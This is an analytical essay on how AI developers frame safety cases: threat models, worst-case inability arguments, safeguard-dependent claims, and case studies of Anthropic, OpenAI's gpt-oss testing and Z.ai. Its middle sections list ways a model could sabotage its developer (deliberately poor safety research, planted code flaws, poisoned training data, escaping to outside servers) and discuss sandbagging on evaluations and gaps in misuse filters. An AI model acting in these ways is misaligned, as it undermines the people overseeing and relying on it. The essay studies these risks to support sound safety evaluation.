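The choice of harms is mostly a matter of priorities. In an appendix to its February report, Anthropic argues that concentrating on a few risks is a more promising way to develop robust safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin" over many. It looks for threats that are both likely and potentially very damaging, and sometimes estimates this combination by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability. For a threat to qualify, AI must add to the danger already posed by existing technology. Anthropic gives less weight to kinds of attack that have historically been rare or done little damage, unless it has a specific reason to think AI will change that. It gives more weight to threats that would arrive with little warning, because there would be less time to respond.

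This is a good argument for studying some harms before others. It doesn't establish that a model is safe once its developer has dealt with the highest-priority harms, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does. Anthropic's policy says catastrophic risks are only some of the risks it considers important, and leaves others to its usage rules and its research on social effects. Mowshowitz sees value in concrete threat models but fears that a short list will draw attention away from threats that aren't on it. Anthropic would presumably answer that safeguards built for one severe threat often help with others, though it claims only that they are "often partially generalizable".

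The strongest reason to leave intended use out of the claim is that misusers won't keep to it. For example, Anthropic's terms forbid outsiders from using its tools to develop competing frontier models. In the Opus 4.6 report, the company expected this ban to prevent at least large, long-running projects of this kind. But it rated the ban only a weak safeguard against sabotage at other developers, partly because Anthropic's privacy commitments limit enforcement.

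However, this reason applies to only some of the threats on developers' lists. It applies to weapons, where the danger comes from a person who wants to do harm, but much less to harm that a model causes during authorised use by a company's own employees. Anthropic decides which of its teams use Claude and what Claude can access, just as RobotCorp chose one department for its coding agent. For those uses, the company could write down an operating context and expect its staff to respect it.

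Another reason to name a specific harm is that researchers can test for it. They can ask what a beginner would have to do to carry out a particular attack and measure whether the model helps, but they can't test a model for safety in general. OpenAI tracks a category of harm only if it can devise evaluations that closely follow the potential for severe harm.

Developers' choice of which harms to examine can depend on how easy they are to test for. The threat Anthropic describes from automated research extends to energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now it tests only for AI research, partly because AI models are probably strongest there and partly because it is easier to assess. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that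 plausibly include automation and is likely to accelerate further. These criteria measure automation at one company and progress across the AI industry. Anthropic connects them to the wider threat by arguing that faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers sooner. However, the tests could still miss a model that was unusually good at weapons engineering and mediocre at AI research.

### The settings inside threat models

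In practice, threat models are less independent of context than these reasons suggest. The report on Claude Opus 4.6 is a good test because Anthropic stated its scope plainly. The report covers threats caused "largely by model actions" and excludes those in which people who intend harm play a central role. It concludes that the risk is very low but not negligible. So far, this claim is limited by actor and by harm.

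Anthropic's definition of sabotage includes the setting in which a model operates. Sabotage occurs when a model with "powerful affordances within an organization" (actions its access allows) uses them to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a future catastrophe. By this definition, a model with no tools that helps somebody plan dinner can't commit sabotage, whatever its goals, but the same model could if a government department gave it the right access.

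Anthropic then describes eight pathways. Six of them concern its own organisation:

- doing safety research badly on purpose, across many tasks;
- sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research;
- planting weaknesses in code for later models to use;
- corrupting the training data of later models;
- escaping to outside servers and operating there;
- running without authorisation on Anthropic's own computers.

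Another is sabotage of research at other well-resourced AI developers, and the last is distortion of decisions inside major governments. Anthropic focuses on its own use because it is likely to give its models powerful access before anyone else does, and because sabotage there could most affect how AI develops. It thinks governments account for most of the risk that remains outside AI developers. A few months earlier, Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) also focused on the company itself and major governments, because the model would probably have the most power to act there.

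Context also affects how likely Anthropic thinks the harm is. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic writes that serious sabotage would be very unlikely if models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical work and people were heavily involved whenever they used them. It would be highly plausible if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little supervision. The two cases differ in how people use the model as well as in what it can do. A car's developer reasons similarly when estimating how many hours the car will spend in heavy rain.

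The government pathway relies on such an estimate. Anthropic gives a low rating partly on the grounds that governments adopt new technology cautiously, and so would probably give its models less freedom than Anthropic does. It treats the absence of heavy government reliance on Claude as an assumption that could fail. Credible evidence that a major government using Claude had let any language model heavily influence its high-stakes decisions would cast doubt on the whole assessment. The threat-scoped document therefore includes an explicit assumption about operating context and an event that would overturn it, a form that a safety engineer would recognise.

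The evidence for this argument is weaker than its form suggests. Anthropic relied on "a few very lightweight assessments" to judge whether Opus 4.6 would behave differently when working for a government or a rival developer. It acknowledged that its limited knowledge of government use made realistic testing harder. Khlaaf and the York researchers would predict this difficulty when a developer has to argue about a setting that someone else controls.

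Another problem is whether the list of threats is complete. Anthropic claimed only that its eight pathways, together with others that have similar risk factors and remedies, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk. In April, the company published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later, it had to clarify that some passages concerned only failures like those it had found in that model, not every future alignment risk. By August, completeness had become a separate claim, under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient".

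Mowshowitz disagrees with that claim. A developer that lists eight dangers and explains how it has dealt with each has shown that it can handle dangers it thought of. He argues that this would be good evidence about unforeseen dangers only if the developer hadn't prepared for those eight in particular, as with a held-out test. Hazard lists for a defined environment have the same weakness, but an assessor can at least visit RobotCorp's factory and look for hazards the list missed.

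### A threat model named after a setting

Anthropic has since put the setting in the heading. The February *Risk Report* used the heading "high-stakes sabotage opportunities for AI models". By July, the policy referred to misaligned AI systems "in high-stakes settings", and the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses the heading "Misalignment in high-stakes settings". The August edition also distinguishes between contexts, claiming that for some kinds of misalignment, use outside the company is less likely to lead to catastrophe than use inside it. The definition of misalignment, which Mowshowitz quotes, also concerns a particular computation that a model performs "in a given context".

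The threat has become narrower in another respect, though, so the threat model may not have turned into a description of an operating context. The February version included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" among the ways a model could cause sabotage. The August version leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes, as Mowshowitz points out. He thinks this is a serious omission, because most of what he saw in OpenAI's failures before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, was incidental damage rather than harm the agents intended.

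The change makes the ratings harder to compare. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The higher rating therefore applies to a threat with one fewer cause than the lower rating did.

Suppose a coding agent at Anthropic introduces a bug that invalidates a year of safety tests. The August threat model covers this if the agent was pursuing its own aims but not if it made a mistake, although the tests would be equally worthless in both cases. At RobotCorp, Claim B would cover both causes, because an employer has to prevent injuries to workers whatever the agent was trying to do. Anthropic's claim covers only one kind of cause and one kind of outcome, in settings where that outcome would be worst.

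The same pattern appears at other developers. Google DeepMind's level for harmful manipulation refers to changing people's beliefs and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts". OpenAI's description of Astra assumes the right tools and access. In weapons threat models, the context is mostly the attacker's circumstances, such as training, money and other sources of help. For new weapons, Anthropic measures the help a model gives relative to a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

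So threat models contain a good deal of context, but developers use it differently from safety engineers. RobotCorp names its product development team to limit its claim to that team. Anthropic names its own offices and government departments because it expects most of the danger there, but its claim about Opus 4.6 covers the model wherever people use it. A developer that correctly identifies the most dangerous settings might not need to examine the thousands of others, provided that a model that is safe in those settings is also safe everywhere else.

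## Arguing from the worst case: the steps and what they presume

The simplest reason to think a model is safe in every setting is that it can't cause the harm at all. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) use the term "inability argument" for the argument that an AI system can't cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. They compare the system to a robber and the harm to the theft of a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is in jail or doesn't steal. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who can't walk yet, so the diamond's safety doesn't depend on where it is or who is guarding it.

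If the argument holds, a developer doesn't need a written operating context to find hazards or estimate exposure for that one harm. According to the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, people make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability evaluations to show that a system is safe.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) makes a stronger version of the claim, that the system can't cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it. It lists training the model to refuse harmful requests as one support. This doesn't fit the claim, because a model that refuses may still be able to cause serious harm, and someone who can retrain it can remove the refusals.

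Clymer and colleagues intended the inability argument to accompany a description of the setting, not replace it. Their safety case has six steps. The first is to define the system and where it will operate, for example a chat console open to 1,000 test users. The third is to justify assumptions about that setting, such as that the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) are secure. The inability argument comes later, as one way to show that part of the system is safe.

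### The argument in symbols

Take a harm h, a model m and a set C of realistic contexts. Let R(m, c) be the risk that m causes h in context c during the period covered, and let t be the highest acceptable risk. The claim is:

R(m, c) ≤ t for every c in C

C may have thousands of members, so testers examine a single context, c*, and argue in two steps:

- R(m, c*) ≤ t
- R(m, c) ≤ R(m, c*) for every c in C

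The claim follows from these two steps, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. The setting c* can be artificial, provided it is at least as dangerous as every real one.

The claim limits the risk in each context separately, so the risk across all contexts can be much higher. If 1,000 people try to misuse a model and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. Clymer and colleagues give the general formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for n systems that each have probability p of causing harm, but consider it a poor model of the real risk, partly because a developer who notices a failed attempt can respond before the next one. This reason applies to a model on the developer's own servers, but not to a copy on someone else's.

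The first step also needs its own argument, because testers can't measure R directly by having a model help with a real biological attack. Clymer and colleagues would have a red team (people who play the attacker) list ways to cause the harm, then design safer proxy tasks that any model able to cause the harm in one of those ways could also complete. The model must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning (further training aimed at a particular task). The developer then has to argue that fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability, that the model will remain incapable throughout the period covered, and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers.

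They rate arguments of this kind as practical and potentially very strong, but expect the arguments to stop working as models improve. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

### The cyber template from top to bottom

Goemans and colleagues' template, the source of claim A, shows how a developer might fill in these steps. Its objective is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed. They don't put a number on "unacceptable" because they think that nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical thresholds for frontier AI and that a number would suggest more rigour than exists. In their template, t is therefore a judgement rather than a probability.

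The next level down is the risk model behind claim A, in which a technical non-expert attacks critical infrastructure with the AI model's help. The attacker might be a data analyst who knows little or nothing about cybersecurity and has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The analyst must not reach the level of an apprentice, who has one to three years of professional experience.

Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the "easiest" risk models, meaning those that demand the least skill. They think an AI model that can't help with these is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. A developer that also gives the AI model the best available tools is testing the least demanding attack under the most favourable conditions. If the AI model still fails, the developer infers that it would fail in all other cases.

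The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver must break into a specially prepared system and find a hidden string of characters. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how well people at each skill level do without the model. They can measure this by experiment, but volunteers may be less determined than real attackers.

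Evaluators must then choose whether to give the puzzles to the model alone, to the model with a person who offers hints, or to novices who consult the model in a chat window. The choice matters because an attacker with some technical skill could get better results by building an agent than by chatting with the model. Goemans and colleagues work through the setting in which a person offers the model hints.

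The bottom step of the argument is the result that the model scored below the apprentice. This supports the objective only if the evaluators made no serious errors and drew out as much of the model's ability as the risk model requires.

This reasoning covers only conventional attacks, which use known techniques. Nobody can write a test for an attack method nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues handle novel attacks separately. The developer has to monitor the use of its model and the wider threat landscape, commit to revising the safety case if a new kind of attack appears, and have an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. This plan is sensible, but it works only where the developer can see what users are doing and withdraw the model, so it isn't an inability argument. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters: harm could occur faster than the developer can respond,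 and developers have strong incentives not to shut down or withdraw a model.

That helps explain why they want a real case to specify the deployment context. If the developer distributes copies of its model, the case needs more foresight and a risk analysis that will stay valid for longer. Even a template designed to show that a model is safe without safeguards depends on how people will access the model.

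The side-claim above the cyber argument, that the list of risks is complete and the total risk is acceptable, needs its own support. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to support it with assessments by third parties, including governments, or with standard hazard analyses. Hazard analyses usually start from a defined system in defined surroundings, which a threat-scoped claim doesn't provide.

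Adding up the risks is simple if they have numbers. Five domains that each carry a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year could together carry a risk of almost 1 in 2,000. A developer could limit the total by dividing an overall allowance among the domains, as RobotCorp's case does among causes. With a qualitative threshold, the developer can't do this calculation and has to judge whether five risks that are acceptable individually are also acceptable together.

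### Three models with the same test result

The invented figures below show how the inference from the testers' worst case, c*, can succeed or fail. Here c* is an attacker who has retrained a copy of the model. The figures are risks per million per year, and the limit t is 100.

| | True risk in a public app | True risk in c* | True risk with an attacker's secret data | Testers' estimate for c* | Does the claim hold? |
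|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 40 | 35 | 40 | Yes |
| Model 2 | 1 | 40 | 300 | 40 | No, because c* isn't the worst case |
| Model 3 | 1 | 250 | 200 | 40 | No, because the tests missed an ability |

The secret data might be a private collection of unpublished software flaws, which Goemans and colleagues think a nation state could have but evaluators might lack. The testers of model 2 measured the risk in c* correctly but overlooked this attacker. The testers of model 3 chose the right setting but didn't elicit what the model could do there.

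All three teams have the same estimate, which is well under the limit. A low score alone therefore can't establish that the claim holds. The developer also has to defend the premises that connect the score to every other context.

### Which contexts are realistic?

One premise is that C contains every realistic context. Goemans and colleagues define a realistic setting by the prompts, resources and "practical and typical" enhancements that people may use with the model. "Typical" is an odd fit for a worst-case argument, since the most dangerous attacker is unlikely to be typical.

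*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* drops the word "realistic", which creates the opposite problem. With enough money, data and expertise, somebody could retrain almost any model so heavily that the original contributed very little. The developer has to limit what the claim covers, because a claim that included this person would be false of nearly every model and would not help in assessing the one in question.

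Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team will miss some routes to harm. They ask that it be "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers, which means working out who those attackers might be, what resources they have and how motivated they are. This comparison is easier to support than a claim that the red team found every route. However, Goemans and colleagues note that governments may keep certain methods of attack secret, and suggest that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities.

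A developer can probably best defend the premise by publishing the skill, money, time and data it assumes an attacker has. Outsiders can then see which attackers exceed those limits and argue about whether that matters. The drawback is that "any realistic setting" is then defined by assumptions about attackers, which can be wrong or go out of date.

### Building the worst case

The argument also assumes that one context is the most dangerous and that testers can build it. But contexts can't always be ranked by danger. A web browser may help a model most with biology, while a command line helps it most with hacking. Attackers can be hard to rank too, such as when one has money and another has a job inside the target organization.

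Developers can answer this by building a separate c* for each harm, or even for each route to it, and giving the model advantages that no real attacker would have all at once. They need an upper bound on the risks in C, but no member of C has to reach it. This approach works well when the advantages add up, as when testers remove a model's refusals and also give it more computing power, but less well when they conflict. Training that makes a model better at one part of an attack could make it worse at another, so the version with the most training may not be the most dangerous.

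Some worst cases are hard to construct. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which applies inability arguments to models that manipulate people, notes that realistic tests of manipulation need human participants. Researchers can hardly expose them to a model trying to do as much harm as it can. An alternative is an indirect inability argument, which shows that the model lacks a skill the harm requires, such as strategic planning or an understanding of what other people believe. Such skills are easier to test, but the argument fails if the model can cause the harm without them. A model that can't plan might still persuade some people by trying many approaches on many targets.

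### Matching the effort of real misusers

The argument also presumes that testers bring out at least as much of the model's ability as real misusers would. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, treats a capability claim that omits the elicitation method as a claim about one test configuration. It cites the evaluators Apollo Research, who observed that models which fail without tools often succeed with a better set-up.

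Suppose a model has a dangerous skill, but a test procedure brings it out in only 5% of attempts. The model will fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence that it lacks the skill. If the procedure brought out the skill in half of all attempts, the model would fail ten in a row only about 0.1% of the time, so ten failures would be strong evidence.

To estimate how often a procedure detects a capability, testers need a reference model already known to have it, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls a positive control. If the procedure can't get a model known to be capable of hacking to hack, its failure with a new model is little evidence that the new model can't. Testers also need to know how often the procedure reports the capability in models that lack it, because the strength of the evidence depends on the gap between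 the two rates. Positive controls help, but the procedure may draw out the reference model's abilities more easily than those of the model under test.

A model might even hide its abilities by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. As their main defence, Clymer and colleagues propose fine-tuning the model on human demonstrations of the task. A model that still fails after this training probably can't do the task, at least by the demonstrated method. But they note that the model might be capable of a different method, the demonstrations might be too few or too similar, the training might not work, or an advanced model might resist it. They acknowledge that researchers don't yet understand well when fine-tuning reliably reveals an ability.

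Their best answer is a margin of safety, which testers estimate by trying the model on easier versions of each dangerous task. If a model struggles to follow simple instructions, a modest mistake in elicitation won't change the conclusion that it can't run a cyber-attack. The Institute agrees that confidence in an inability argument should fall as results approach the threshold. The argument therefore becomes less reliable as models become more capable and their release becomes more likely to be disputed.

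### Capability, other models and time

Testers who look for the setting in which a model is most capable assume that danger rises with capability. This is plausible for weapons, but not for harm through error, where a more capable model may well be safer. The danger of deliberate misuse also depends on how many attackers can use the model, and a mediocre model that runs on a laptop could reach far more of them than an excellent one that needs a data centre.

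The usual reply is to confine the argument to abilities that the harm requires. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call these "bottleneck capabilities" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer. If a model lacks a skill that attackers need and can't get elsewhere, it doesn't matter how cheap the model is. It is hard to show that a skill is a bottleneck before anybody has found a way around it.

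Arguing from the worst case also presumes that the model acts alone. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people can misuse combinations of models even when each model is safe individually.

Many copies of one model can also work together. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a large group of AI systems might develop a weapon that none of them could develop alone, by sharing what each has worked out. They propose measuring how the quality of the work changes as the group grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000, but expect standard tests to become impractical at large scales. A developer can reasonably argue that the worst case should include whatever other systems an attacker has at the time, but then c* depends on other companies' products, and each new release is a reason to test again.

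Finally, the argument presumes that nothing important changes during the period covered. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a model that can't develop a biological weapon but continues to learn from hundreds of conversations with biology professors, until it can infer steps it didn't know before. Better scaffolding can also make a model more capable even if its weights never change. They suggest that the developer either leave a margin large enough to absorb the likely gains, or monitor progress and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous. The second option requires the developer to keep the weights secure.

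The risk can change even if neither the model nor its tools change. Tse and colleagues note that the same capability may be above or below an acceptable threshold depending on how well society can resist and recover from an attack at the time of release. For example, patched software is harder to break into, and a new method of attack makes an old model more useful to criminals.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

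In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, so anyone could download it, retrain it and run it where OpenAI couldn't monitor it. The company therefore had to consider what the most hostile user could do with the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to simulate that case before the release. Other developers had reported how often their open models refused unsafe requests, which shows little about a copy that somebody has retrained.

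OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions. The first is whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the company's High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, which is a question about inability. The second is whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, which is a question about marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what is already available.

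The assumed attacker was a skilled team with good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but it couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That limit is sensible, because a team that could build one would have little need of gpt-oss.

OpenAI's researchers trained away almost all of the model's refusals and then made one version as capable as they could in biology and another in hacking. They didn't do the same for AI self-improvement, the third category OpenAI tracks, because the model was far below the High threshold and they thought extra training was unlikely to get it there.

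They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High in both areas, and those of three leading open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They also used human experts' scores where they could.

In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. It was very good at written questions but fell short of the expert standard at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a web browser. It was generally the most capable of the open models, though on most tests another open model already came close to the version OpenAI planned to release.

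In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. On simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, neither model succeeded without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach a 75% success rate on professional-level puzzles. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced group searching published code for weaknesses, but would probably deter attackers trying to stay hidden on a live system. The danger of an ability that may take hundreds of tries to work therefore depends on whether failed attempts have consequences for the attacker.

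OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model hadn't reached High in either area, and the company released it.

The study is strongest on elicitation, because OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model dangerous using training methods that few attackers could match. However, they mainly used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Clymer and colleagues regard a failure of reinforcement learning as weaker evidence than a failure after training on demonstrations, because reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage a model to explore intelligently. OpenAI did try demonstrations for hacking, and they didn't help.

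The lack of progress in hacking is also hard to interpret. The model may have had no more ability to bring out, or the procedure may have been poor at bringing it out. A positive control would have helped distinguish these explanations. The researchers attributed most of gpt-oss's failures to general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon. Better scaffolding might reduce these weaknesses, and the researchers acknowledged that theirs was simple.

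They also noted that their training data was small and had gaps, the scores were noisy, and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. They hadn't retrained the rival open models, so those models' worst cases were probably worse than the comparison showed. That would make gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, so the claim about marginal risk errs on the side of caution in this respect.

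Before the release, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting nine, and judged that OpenAI had at least partly dealt with all six of the most urgent. The review was deliberately narrow, in that OpenAI considered only improvements it could make within 14 business days and didn't ask METR whether releasing the model was a good idea.

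METR's main remaining concern was about the threshold, t. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High biological capability in advance, but it didn't reveal what they were or how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore check that the retrained model scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from the threshold. The margin may have been small, since METR described o3 as close to the High threshold and o3 had already exceeded the expert standard on three of four biology tests. The exception was the test of laboratory procedures, so much depended on that one result.

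The assumed attacker also left a gap, because OpenAI didn't ask METR to consider somebody with more resources who increased the model's dangerous abilities, perhaps by accident, and shared the result. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own research and then publishes the weights, which an attacker with no special skill could download. C therefore has to include what people can get from others as well as what they can make themselves.

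### Open-weight models after gpt-oss

OpenAI can't set a date when people will stop using gpt-oss. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people were downloading it more than three million times a month from one site alone, and that nobody has a reliable way to stop the use of existing copies. The inability argument made in August 2025 therefore has to hold for as long as people keep those copies, whatever tools, data and partner models they have during that time.

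Some developers have since accepted the method as a standard. Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests after hostile fine-tuning a "necessary step" for open-weight releases. They want developers to assess the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible, apply lower capability thresholds than for a closed model, and evaluate again after any material change in the training, tools or release method.

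They share Wallace and colleagues' worry about judging each release by its marginal risk. If every new open model adds 5% to the danger from the models already available, each release looks minor, but ten releases raise the danger by 63%. This increase shows up against an absolute limit but not in a comparison with existing models, because that baseline rises with every release. This is a good reason to make t public.

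Developers could also try to ensure that a model lacks a dangerous ability by keeping the relevant material out of its training data. A model can't be retrained to recall something it never learned, although a user can still supply the missing information. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on its biological ability. Casper and colleagues reviewed several studies and think filtering works better when developers remove whole scientific fields rather than narrow topics. It is less clear how filtering would help with hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

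The argument has also come under the most pressure in hacking. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that leading open models are 6 to 12 months behind closed ones. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that two security evaluations found GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding weaknesses in software. OpenAI announced in September that Astra had reached its Critical threshold in cybersecurity. If the 6-to-12-month lag holds, an open model with abilities similar to Astra's will appear between March and September 2027, and no one will be able to make an inability argument about hacking for it.

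Z.ai has already moved away from such an argument. In August, it said it would delay publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Only selected security partners had access in the meantime. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that the company also published a record of 2,436 weaknesses in 269 open-source projects. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said this was the first time, to his knowledge, that a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying a model's weights.

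The delay gave defenders some time to repair their software, but it didn't make the model less capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that safeguards on open-weight models are much easier to remove than those on closed ones, so an attacker with a copy may soon be able to remove the controls Z.ai strengthened. For those two weeks, the case for safety depended on who had access to the model and what they had agreed to do with it.

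## When safeguards carry the argument, the context has to be named

Z.ai relied on more than the model itself when it restricted access to GLM-5.3. A developer making a safeguard-dependent argument accepts that a model may be able to cause a harm, and relies on measures around the model to prevent it, such as filters, checks on users and security for the weights. The conclusion can therefore differ between two copies of the same network. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is. Fable 5 has more filters and is generally available, while Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. An inability argument would have to lead to the same conclusion about both.

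For known biological weapons, the two kinds of claim look like this:

| | Inability claim | Safeguard-dependent claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model can't give a beginner significant help with a weapon | Safeguards stop a beginner from getting significant help from the model |
| Evidence | The model fails relevant tasks with its safeguards removed | Testers can't get past the safeguards, and the safeguards run wherever people can reach the model |
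| A new way to reach the model | No effect, if the worst-case test was sound | Outside the claim until somebody shows that the safeguards run there |
| A stolen copy | The claim still holds | The claim fails, so the developer must also show that theft is unlikely |

The need for a complete list of channels follows from the logic. Let D be the developer's list of deployment channels, the routes by which people or software reach the model m. Let s(d) be the safeguards that run in channel d, R the risk and t the highest acceptable risk. The developer has to show that:

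- R(m with s(d), d) ≤ t for every d in D
- D contains every channel

Testers who argue that a model can't cause a harm can skip the ordinary settings because they have tested one that is at least as dangerous. This doesn't work when the argument relies on safeguards, because the most dangerous setting has none, and the developer has already conceded that the model might cause the harm there.

Suppose a model has ten channels, and filters stop 99% of attempted misuse in nine of them but don't run in the tenth. If attempts are spread evenly, about 10.9% succeed. Improving the filters so that they stop 99.9% only reduces this to 10.1%, because nearly all the successes come through the tenth channel.

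### The move to safeguards for biological weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, contained a rule for switching from an inability argument to one based on safeguards. Anthropic had to show that a model fell well short of significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If it couldn't, it would act as though the model had crossed that threshold and strengthen its safeguards, even without proof that the model was dangerous.

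Anthropic made the switch that same month, when it released Claude Opus 4. OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as having High biological and chemical capability as a precaution. About three weeks later it released gpt-oss, justified by an inability argument. OpenAI could put filters around ChatGPT agent because it ran on the company's own servers, but it couldn't rely on filters for gpt-oss, which anyone could download.

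Under its policy, Anthropic then had to assess whether its safeguards were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Red teams and bug bounties can help test how strong the safeguards are. Whether the safeguards cover every channel is a separate question, because even a filter that nobody can defeat does nothing where it isn't running. Mowshowitz writes that if somebody told him they had got around Anthropic's filters, he would think there was a good chance they had avoided the filters altogether.

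The policy was also vague about who it covered. Anthropic's deployment standards were for external users ("our users and customers") and internal users ("our employees"). A contractor paid by an outside firm to test the model doesn't clearly belong to either group.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's main filters against biological misuse are blocking classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers in real time. According to The Next Web, which quotes extensively from the August 2026 Risk Report, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors use such platforms to talk to a model or rate its answers, and the developer uses the results to improve it. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations.

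Outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted these people. Anthropic found that many of the vendors had no screening that could stop even the least sophisticated attackers in its threat models, and acknowledged that before April 2026 a hostile person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

The immediate cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so no suspicious conversation reached a reviewer. In October 2024, Anthropic had described its planned safeguards as four layers, each of which would catch misuse that got past the others. Two layers that each miss 10% of misuse together miss only 1% if they fail independently, but they miss all of it if a single setting turns off both.

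The same 2024 plan allowed Anthropic to relax its filters for trusted partners, with careful vetting to compensate. The contractors used the relaxed filters but had not been carefully vetted.

The Next Web doesn't explain how Anthropic found the gap. The classifiers' alerts can't have revealed it, because the alerts were off too. The same month the gap ended, an outside tip led Anthropic to a separate failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's programming interface, and used models outside their assigned work. One of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, was exposed this way for about two weeks and had no blocking classifiers for biology during that time. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it.

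To check for misuse of the unfiltered platforms, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found a few that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

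The 378 red-teaming conversations are reassuring in that they show the check could recognise at least some dangerous requests, but judging its sensitivity would also require knowing how many such conversations it missed. An attacker working as a red teamer would have been hardest to spot in these conversations, because hostile requests would have looked like assigned work. A random sample of 30 of them had only about an 8% chance of including any particular conversation.

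Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is, the reasoning is that significant help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over several weeks. Mowshowitz disagrees, because an attacker might have only one problem left, which a single exchange could solve. Short conversations are also weak evidence that a person spent little time with the model, since contractors averaged 2,700 exchanges each. Anthropic's review can't establish its conclusion, but the conclusion is still plausible, since very few people want to build such weapons and most contractors probably didn't know the filters were off.

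Anthropic was more worried by what the gap implied about its other safeguards, writing that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also raised its February 2026 rating of the risk posed by known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", although its review had found no misuse.

### Which document would have exposed the gap?

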